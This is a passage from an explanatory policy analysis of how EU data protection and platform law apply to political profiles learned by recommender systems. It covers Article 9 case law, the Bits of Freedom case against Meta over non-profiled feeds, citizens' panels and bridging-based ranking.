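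Since 2022, China has required recommender companies to register if their services can influence public opinion or mobilise people. They must file information about the algorithm and an assessment of its safety, and give inspectors technical help and data. The rules also cover the "tags" that companies attach to users, and they require recommenders to promote "mainstream" values. An authority with access to a political direction could use it to find dissidents as easily as to protect them, so broad inspection powers need limits on what inspectors can do with the data.

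### Does a learned direction "reveal" political opinions?

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, prohibits processing personal data "revealing" political opinions unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Brazil, South Korea and Switzerland also have special rules for such data.

A platform keeps each user's embedding with the account it belongs to, so the embedding is almost certainly personal data. Data protection authorities can therefore demand access to it under Article 58 of the GDPR, without using the DSA. It is much harder to say whether unlabelled numbers "reveal" an opinion.

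Bouchaud and Ramaciotti describe a dilemma about whether the law covers political profiles that a recommender learns by accident. If it does, regulators have to decide how accurate a profile must be to count, and many ordinary systems might turn out to be illegal. Otherwise, a platform could use explanation methods to find the political direction, target people with it and still claim to comply.

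They also raise the problem of proxies. Suppose a model represents an unprotected trait, such as interest in hunting, along almost the same direction as politics. Allowing platforms to use the trait freely would let them choose it because it tracks politics, but prohibiting its use could also prohibit many common machine learning methods.

The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted "revealing" broadly in three cases:

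- **A partner's name (2022).** A Lithuanian law required some people to declare their interests, and the authorities published the declarations online. The Court held that publishing a spouse's or partner's name could reveal someone's sexual orientation indirectly, and that indirect disclosure was enough.
- **Visits to websites (2023).** In a case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the Court held that linking people's visits to certain websites with their accounts could reveal sensitive information. It did not matter whether the information was correct or whether Meta was trying to obtain it.
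- **Orders from a pharmacy (2024).** The Court treated orders for non-prescription medicines as health data, even though the customer might have bought them for someone else. Its adviser, Advocate General Szpunar, had argued that such orders supported only uncertain conclusions about a person's health.

Together, these rulings weaken a platform's most obvious defences, which are that it learned users' politics by accident, that the profile reveals their politics only indirectly, and that the profile is wrong for some users.

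An Austrian case involved a system closer to a recommender. The postal service used an algorithm to estimate people's affinity for political parties from social and demographic data. One man was offended to learn that it had linked him to a party he did not support. Austrian courts treated these estimates as special category data. When the dispute reached the Court of Justice in 2023, the only question was what conditions he had to meet to claim compensation.

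The postal service wanted the political scores and labelled them, but a recommender's embedding contains no such score until someone finds the right weights and multiplies the embedding by them.

### The case against a broad reading

If Article 9 covers any data from which a skilled analyst could infer someone's politics, it covers almost everything people do online. A newspaper subscription, a postcode and a taste in music all provide some evidence of political views. A rule this broad would make it hard to run any personalised news service without asking every reader for explicit consent, and people would soon click "agree" without reading.

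Requiring a minimum accuracy would exclude the weakest evidence. If a direction and people's real positions both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.2 puts about 56% of people on the correct side of the average, compared with 50% for guessing. A correlation of 0.5 gives 67%, and the 0.887 from the X reconstruction would give about 85%. Few people would say that a direction with 56% accuracy reveals anyone's politics, while 85% is hard to dismiss. Any cut-off between them would be somewhat arbitrary, though, and a direction that is weak overall could still identify people at the extremes very well.

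Another objection is that people can't read a learned profile directly. They can understand a partner's name or a list of websites, but they can't interpret 256 coordinates without a reference set of people whose politics are known. On this view, the sensitive processing starts when someone extracts the political direction from the coordinates. But a recommender can use the political information in its scores without anyone extracting it, so the effect on users may be the same.

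A strict rule could also discourage companies from testing whether their models have learned users' politics. The test requires political labels, which Article 9 protects. A company that tested carefully would also create evidence against itself, while one that avoided testing could say it knew of no political profile. Regulators could reduce this problem by approving a way to test, for example with volunteers, and by asking companies to fix the model before considering a fine.

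Platforms might also rely on the exception for data that people have "manifestly made public". Follows on X are public, so someone who follows ten socialist MPs has made those ten choices visible, but has not necessarily published the conclusion a model draws from those follows and thousands of other actions.

The second half of Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's dilemma looks less serious than the first. Under guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which represents the EU's privacy authorities, sorting social media users by inferred political belief counts as processing special category data, whether or not the inference is correct and whatever the category is called. A platform that found the direction and used it to target people would therefore have a weak defence, even if it called the direction "segment 14". The DSA also bans advertising based on profiling with such data, even when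 users consent.

That leaves the accidental profile, which nobody has named but which still affects recommendations. The Court's three rulings suggest that Article 9 could cover it, but none of them concerned a learned representation. A case would be strongest if the evidence for the direction met the minimum set out earlier and the company knew about the direction.

### Proposed changes to Article 9

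In November 2025 the Commission proposed changing the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. A leaked draft would have limited Article 9 to data that "directly" reveals a sensitive trait, which would probably have excluded an unlabelled embedding. The Commission dropped that wording from the published proposal.

The proposal did include a new exception for sensitive data that remains in an AI system during its development or operation. The EU's definition of an AI system includes systems that produce recommendations, so platforms could try to use the exception for their recommenders. They would have to take steps to avoid collecting sensitive data and remove any they found. If removal took disproportionate effort, they would have to keep the data from being used to produce outputs.

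This last condition would be demanding for a recommender. A platform that found a Left-Right direction could keep it only if the direction no longer affected what people saw, and the platform would have to show this with removal tests, including a non-linear one. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must both agree on the change before it becomes law.

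## How citizens can challenge a recommender

People in the EU can use different rights to challenge a recommender, depending on whether they object to what it infers about them, how it treats a post they wrote, or how it treats the public as a whole. Unlike the Commission, they cannot order a platform to hand over its model.

| What someone wants to challenge | Route | Who can use it | What they must show | What they can win |
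|---|---|---|---|---|
| An inference about them | Access, correction and objection under the GDPR | The person concerned, or a non-profit group acting for them | Who they are and, for an objection, why their situation justifies it | A copy of the data, a correction, or an end to some uses of it |
| A feed that uses their profile | The non-profiled option (DSA, Article 38) | Any EU user of a very large platform | Nothing | A feed that ignores their profile |
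| A restriction on their post | Complaint to the platform (Article 20), then a dispute body (Article 21) or a court | The author | That the platform misapplied the law or its own rules | An end to the restriction, though a dispute body cannot enforce it |
| A design that affects everyone | Complaint to a national regulator (Article 53), or a court case | Any user, or a group acting for users | A breach of a specific legal duty | An investigation, a fine or a court order |

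### Inferences about a person

The GDPR lets people ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds on them, including what it has inferred. The company normally has a month to reply and must use clear language. A request is more useful if it covers the interests the company has inferred, the posts it recommended and the signals it recorded, as well as the embedding. If someone asks only for the embedding, the company might just send 256 unexplained numbers. The company may also have no political score to send. If nobody there has looked for a political direction in the embeddings, the right of access does not clearly oblige the company to calculate a score.

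Ruohonen (2023), in *Mysterious and Manipulative Black Boxes*, analysed answers to the EU's 2020 consultation on the planned DSA. When asked whether they could find out why a platform had recommended something, 583 respondents said the information was insufficient and 58 said it was at least partly sufficient. One respondent complained that the data "is not available in GDPR requests". People with a grievance are more likely to answer a consultation, so the ten-to-one ratio does not measure public opinion.

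Enforcing the right can take years. In 2018 a man complained that Facebook had not given him access to his data in "Hive", its data warehouse. The Law Society of Ireland's *Meta's challenge to DPC draft decision fails* (2026) reports that the Irish data protection authority had still reached only a draft decision by May 2026, when the High Court rejected Meta's challenge to it. The draft includes fines of up to €430 million and an order about Meta's general data access practices, so the complaint could also lead to better answers for other users.

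People can ask a company to correct a wrong inference. They can also object to the processing, but only if the company's legal basis is "legitimate interests" or a public task. The company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. If the legal basis is consent, people can withdraw it. If it is a contract, they can neither object nor withdraw consent, so it helps to check the legal basis in the privacy policy before planning an objection.

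A wrong label is not enough to win compensation. In the Austrian postal service case, the Court of Justice held that the claimant had to show actual damage, though the damage did not have to be serious.

A citizen's quickest remedy is to switch to a feed that does not use their profile. Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one such option for each recommender. Switching does not delete the profile. The citizen also still follows any accounts they followed because of the algorithm, so those accounts will still appear in the new feed, as in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues.

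### A post that few people see

Suppose a teacher's post about a school closure reaches 200 people, when her posts usually reach 2,000. She can appeal if the platform wrongly classed it as misinformation and demoted it under its rules, but not if the post reached fewer people because the ranking model predicted few replies.

Under the DSA (Council of the European Union, 2022), a platform that demotes a post because it is illegal or breaks the platform's rules must send the author a statement of reasons. She then has at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform cannot leave the decision entirely to software. If the complaint fails, she can go to a certified dispute body, which charges her little or nothing and normally decides within 90 days, or up to 180 in complex cases. If she wins, the platform pays the body's fees and her reasonable expenses. But the platform doesn't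 have to follow the decision, so she may still have to go to court.

None of this covers ordinary ranking. The DSA defines "content moderation", which includes demotion, as action against illegal or rule-breaking content. It defines recommender systems separately, as systems that suggest information or determine its order or prominence. The teacher cannot appeal a low predicted score, because it is not a decision that she broke a rule. A reader who dislikes the order of posts in a feed cannot appeal it for the same reason.

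This limit is reasonable because space at the top of a feed is scarce. Moving one post up moves others down, and platforms could not realistically hear an appeal about every position. But the teacher sees the same 200 views whether the model ranked her post low or the platform demoted it. If she receives no statement of reasons, she cannot tell whether the post simply ranked low or the platform broke its duty to tell her about a demotion. The dissertation *Seeing what others are seeing* considers notices about visibility restrictions as one way to make platforms more observable, and argues that regulation should establish what platforms recommend before asking why.

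In *EU Court of Justice ruling may have just radically changed social media*, Peers (2026) writes that the Court recently declined to apply platforms' exemption from liability where they use an algorithm. If later cases confirm that reading, people harmed by a recommended post might also be able to sue the platform, though the teacher would still have no right to a higher ranking.

### Complaints about the whole system

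Any user can complain to their country's regulator that a platform has broken the DSA, or authorise an organisation to complain for them. The regulator can pass the complaint to its counterpart in the country where the platform is based. For most of the largest platforms, that counterpart is Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's media regulator.

Hundreds of similar complaints might justify an investigation, even though one person's complaint rarely proves a fault in the whole system. X argued that the Irish regulator could not lawfully use information from individual complaints in wider investigations (Irish Examiner, *X challenges media watchdog over handling of information from user complaints*). It lost its High Court challenge in October 2026 (The Irish Times, *Elon Musk’s ‘X’ loses High Court challenge handling of complaints*, 2026).

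The regulator has also been investigating whether X's own complaint system complies with Article 20. A court paused that investigation while Musk and X Holdings challenged it, according to Echo Live's *Elon Musk and X granted High Court permission to challenge*. The High Court rejected Musk's challenge in November 2026. According to The Irish Times' *High Court rejects Elon Musk’s ‘lead’ challenge to Coimisiún na Meán investigation* (2026), the judge intended the ruling to guide shorter judgments in similar cases.

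### Bits of Freedom against Meta

In April 2025 Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, and other organisations complained to the Irish regulator that Meta did not let people keep a feed not based on profiling as their default. Bits of Freedom also pressed Meta directly and, when talks failed, asked the Amsterdam District Court for an urgent order before the Dutch election on 29 October.

Dutch law let Bits of Freedom act for all Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram without signing them up. In its summons, the group put the number of Dutch users at about 9.9 million for Facebook and about 8.2 million for Instagram (Bits of Freedom, 2025). The group qualified for a simpler procedure partly because it wanted changes to the apps and no damages.

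Anyone with a phone could see its evidence about the apps. Instagram's Android app hid the non-profiled feed behind the logo, with no sign that there was a choice. On Facebook, users had to find it in a separate settings menu. Both apps went back to the profiled feed whenever someone closed and reopened them, so a person who opened Instagram ten times a day would have had to select the non-profiled feed about 300 times a month.

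The DSA requires the choice of feed to be "directly and easily accessible" whatever the feeds contain, so the group did not have to prove that the profiled feed favoured a party or harmed anyone. This made the case much easier to win than one about political bias, which would have needed an audit and an agreed baseline.

On 2 October 2025 the court ruled against Meta. *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right* (Golunova, 2025) explains that the judge treated the automatic reset as a "dark pattern", a design that undermines people's choices. Golunova describes part of the outcome as a recommendation, but *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (Amsterdam Court of Appeal, 2026) lists two binding orders. Meta had to remember a user's choice when they moved around the app or reopened it. It also had to make the non-profiled option easy to reach on Instagram's Android home page, Facebook's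 home page and the Reels video sections of both platforms. Meta had two weeks to comply, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day it was late, up to €5 million.

The changes the court ordered came too late for the election. The day before the vote, a judge postponed enforcement of the order until 31 December. Bits of Freedom (2025) reported that Meta had asked for another month. Meta had told the court that it would need six to twelve months, but according to the summons, two weeks would be enough. Meta made the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling, though technical problems delayed them until mid-March for about 4% of users. If the share was the same on both platforms, that was roughly 400,000 people on Facebook and 330,000 on Instagram, with some overlap.

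Meta appealed but withdrew its main objections shortly before the hearing and mostly contested whether the case was urgent. It told the court that it still disagreed about the violation and would argue the point in full proceedings, so Bits of Freedom's (2026) conclusion that Meta no longer disputed the violation is true only of the appeal. On 10 March 2026 the appeal court upheld the orders and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, though Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. Under the old limit, the penalty would have stopped growing after 50 days, and Meta would then have had less reason to comply.

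The appeal court rejected the group's argument about the small arrow beside "For you" on Instagram's iPhone app, which it considered clear enough. It did not consider the complaint that the non-profiled version lacked some functions, because the group had attached no claim to that complaint. The summons also accused Meta of describing its main parameters too vaguely, but neither order dealt with that. Dutch users therefore gained an easier way to avoid Meta's profiling without learning any more about how it works.

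The orders apply only in the Netherlands, and they may not last. Meta has taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will check how the lower courts applied the law. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) notes that a ruling for Bits of Freedom could influence courts elsewhere in the EU, while a ruling for Meta could bring back the old design.

The Irish complaint covers much the same problem and has moved more slowly. In May 2026, about a year after the complaint, Coimisiún na Meán opened two investigations that could lead to a fine of up to 6% of turnover (*Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram*, 2026). Meta denies breaking the law and points out that it announced a non-profiled option in 2023 (Irish Examiner, *Coimisiún na Meán launches investigations into Meta over ‘dark patterns’*). In July it asked the High Court to stop both investigations.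 It argues, among other things, that the regulator named the American parent company when only Meta's Irish subsidiary provides the services in the EU (Western People, *Facebook parent firm Meta launches legal challenge to Coimisiún na Meán investigations*).

An urgent court case was much faster, as the Dutch court issued its order 24 days after the summons. But it needed an organisation that had lawyers and could afford to lose the case. Bits of Freedom asked for its full costs, but the appeal court awarded it €4,697.

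### Citizens' panels and participatory audits

A citizens' panel could give people a say in what the profiled feed is for, which even a perfect choice between two feeds does not give them. The organisers choose members at random so that they resemble the population, much as courts choose juries. Members hear evidence, discuss it with the help of impartial facilitators and make recommendations. Ovadya and Thorburn point to panels on abortion law in Ireland and climate policy in France.

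A citizens' panel on news recommendations could decide, without understanding embeddings, whether political parties should get equal space, for example, or space in proportion to how often they appear in the available articles. Engineers could turn that decision into a target, and auditors could use a method such as RADio to measure how far the recommendations are from it.

The daily viewer survey at NPO, the Dutch public broadcaster, already gives the public some influence over a ranking, but viewers do not deliberate, and NPO decides the questions.

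In a participatory audit, users help choose what to test, collect the evidence and interpret it. Mozilla's study of YouTube was partly participatory, because volunteers decided which videos they regretted. But Mozilla had already chosen regret as the subject. Volunteers who helped design such a study might have asked about something else, such as why local news never appeared. Their findings could then support a complaint to a regulator.

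### Feeds from third parties

People could also choose a ranking made by someone other than the platform, such as a newspaper, a university or a group of volunteers. Bluesky already lets users install feeds made by other people. Outsiders can also reorder a feed without the platform's help, as Piccardi and colleagues did on X with a browser extension.

If a third party only reorders candidates that the platform has already found, the platform's embedding still determines which strangers' posts can appear. A real alternative would need access to the full pool of public posts or its own way of finding candidates. It might also need to know what the user and their friends read, which creates a privacy risk. People could also choose a feed that is more partisan than the platform's own.

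### Ranking that rewards agreement across divides

Bridging-based ranking favours posts that people on different sides approve of. In the invented example below, 80% of users are on the left and 20% on the right. The bridging score is the lower of the two sides' approval rates, which is one simple way to calculate it.

| Post | Approval on the left | Approval on the right | Approval overall | Bridging score |
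|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the right | 90% | 5% | 73% | 5% |
| Attack on the left | 5% | 90% | 22% | 5% |
| Report on hospital waiting times | 60% | 55% | 59% | 55% |
| Appeal from a small religious minority | 35% | 30% | 34% | 30% |

A feed based on what similar users like would show each side its own attack first. A majority vote would show everyone the attack on the right first. Bridging would put the hospital report first.

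Ovadya and Thorburn stress that bridging aims for mutual understanding and trust, which don't require people to agree. They accept that giving more weight to bridging means giving less to engagement, but leave open how much the two conflict. The experiment by Piccardi and colleagues is encouraging, but it tested the effect of changing the amount of hostility in the feed, not of rewarding agreement.

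The last row of the table shows a weakness in the score, which counts only left and right. The appeal ranks second to the hospital report even if 95% of the minority approve of the appeal. Community Notes, which uses a form of bridging, has a related problem, since an accurate note stays hidden if one side rejects it. A bridging system must also work out which side people are on, so mistakes in its political labels affect the ranking. Polis, a consultation tool used in Taiwan, groups participants by how they vote on each other's comments and shows the support in every group. Publishing results this way would at least show when a small group disagreed.

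### Who takes part, and who sets the question

A common objection to giving people more control is that few will use it. Fabbri raises this doubt about the non-profiled feed, and in August 2025 the Commission sought bids for research that would cover how often people use such options. Low use of Meta's old option would not prove the objection right, because the apps kept undoing people's choice.

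The Dutch ruling allows a better test, because Dutch users got the new design in January 2026 while users elsewhere in the EU kept the old one. If use of the non-profiled feed then rose in the Netherlands but not in Belgium, the old design was probably keeping use low. Meta should have the usage figures, and vetted researchers could request them.

Even if only 3% of Dutch Instagram users chose the non-profiled feed, that would be nearly 250,000 people. But publishers would still write for the feed that the other 97% use, so individual choice cannot replace collective decisions about that feed.

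Panels avoid the problem of low take-up because they need only a small random sample, but their members differ in knowledge and confidence. YourView, an Australian website that collected opinions on policies before the 2013 election, published both the percentage in favour of each proposal and a result that gave more weight to participants with high "credibility scores". Equal votes are easier to defend when a panel is deciding what a ranking should aim for, because expertise in machine learning does not entitle anyone to a bigger say in what news is for. Experts are more useful for explaining what each option would do.

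Random selection does not fully protect minorities either. A panel of 100 people has about a 13% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 2% of the population, and even with its fair share of seats, such a group would lose most votes. Organisers can add seats for small groups and publish how each group voted. Legal rights should also limit what a panel can decide, so that a majority cannot, for example, vote for a feed that hides posts by a religious minority.

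The hardest problem is that a platform running its own panel can choose questions that are harmless to it. It might ask people whether they want fewer sensational headlines but never whether it should rank posts by watch time. Meta's own review of the interests it infers about users, for example, covered whether those interests were accurate but not whether people understood their effect. A regulator or another independent body could organise the panel instead and let members add questions. The platform would have to commit in advance to publish its response to each recommendation and to let outsiders test whether it had made the changes it accepted.
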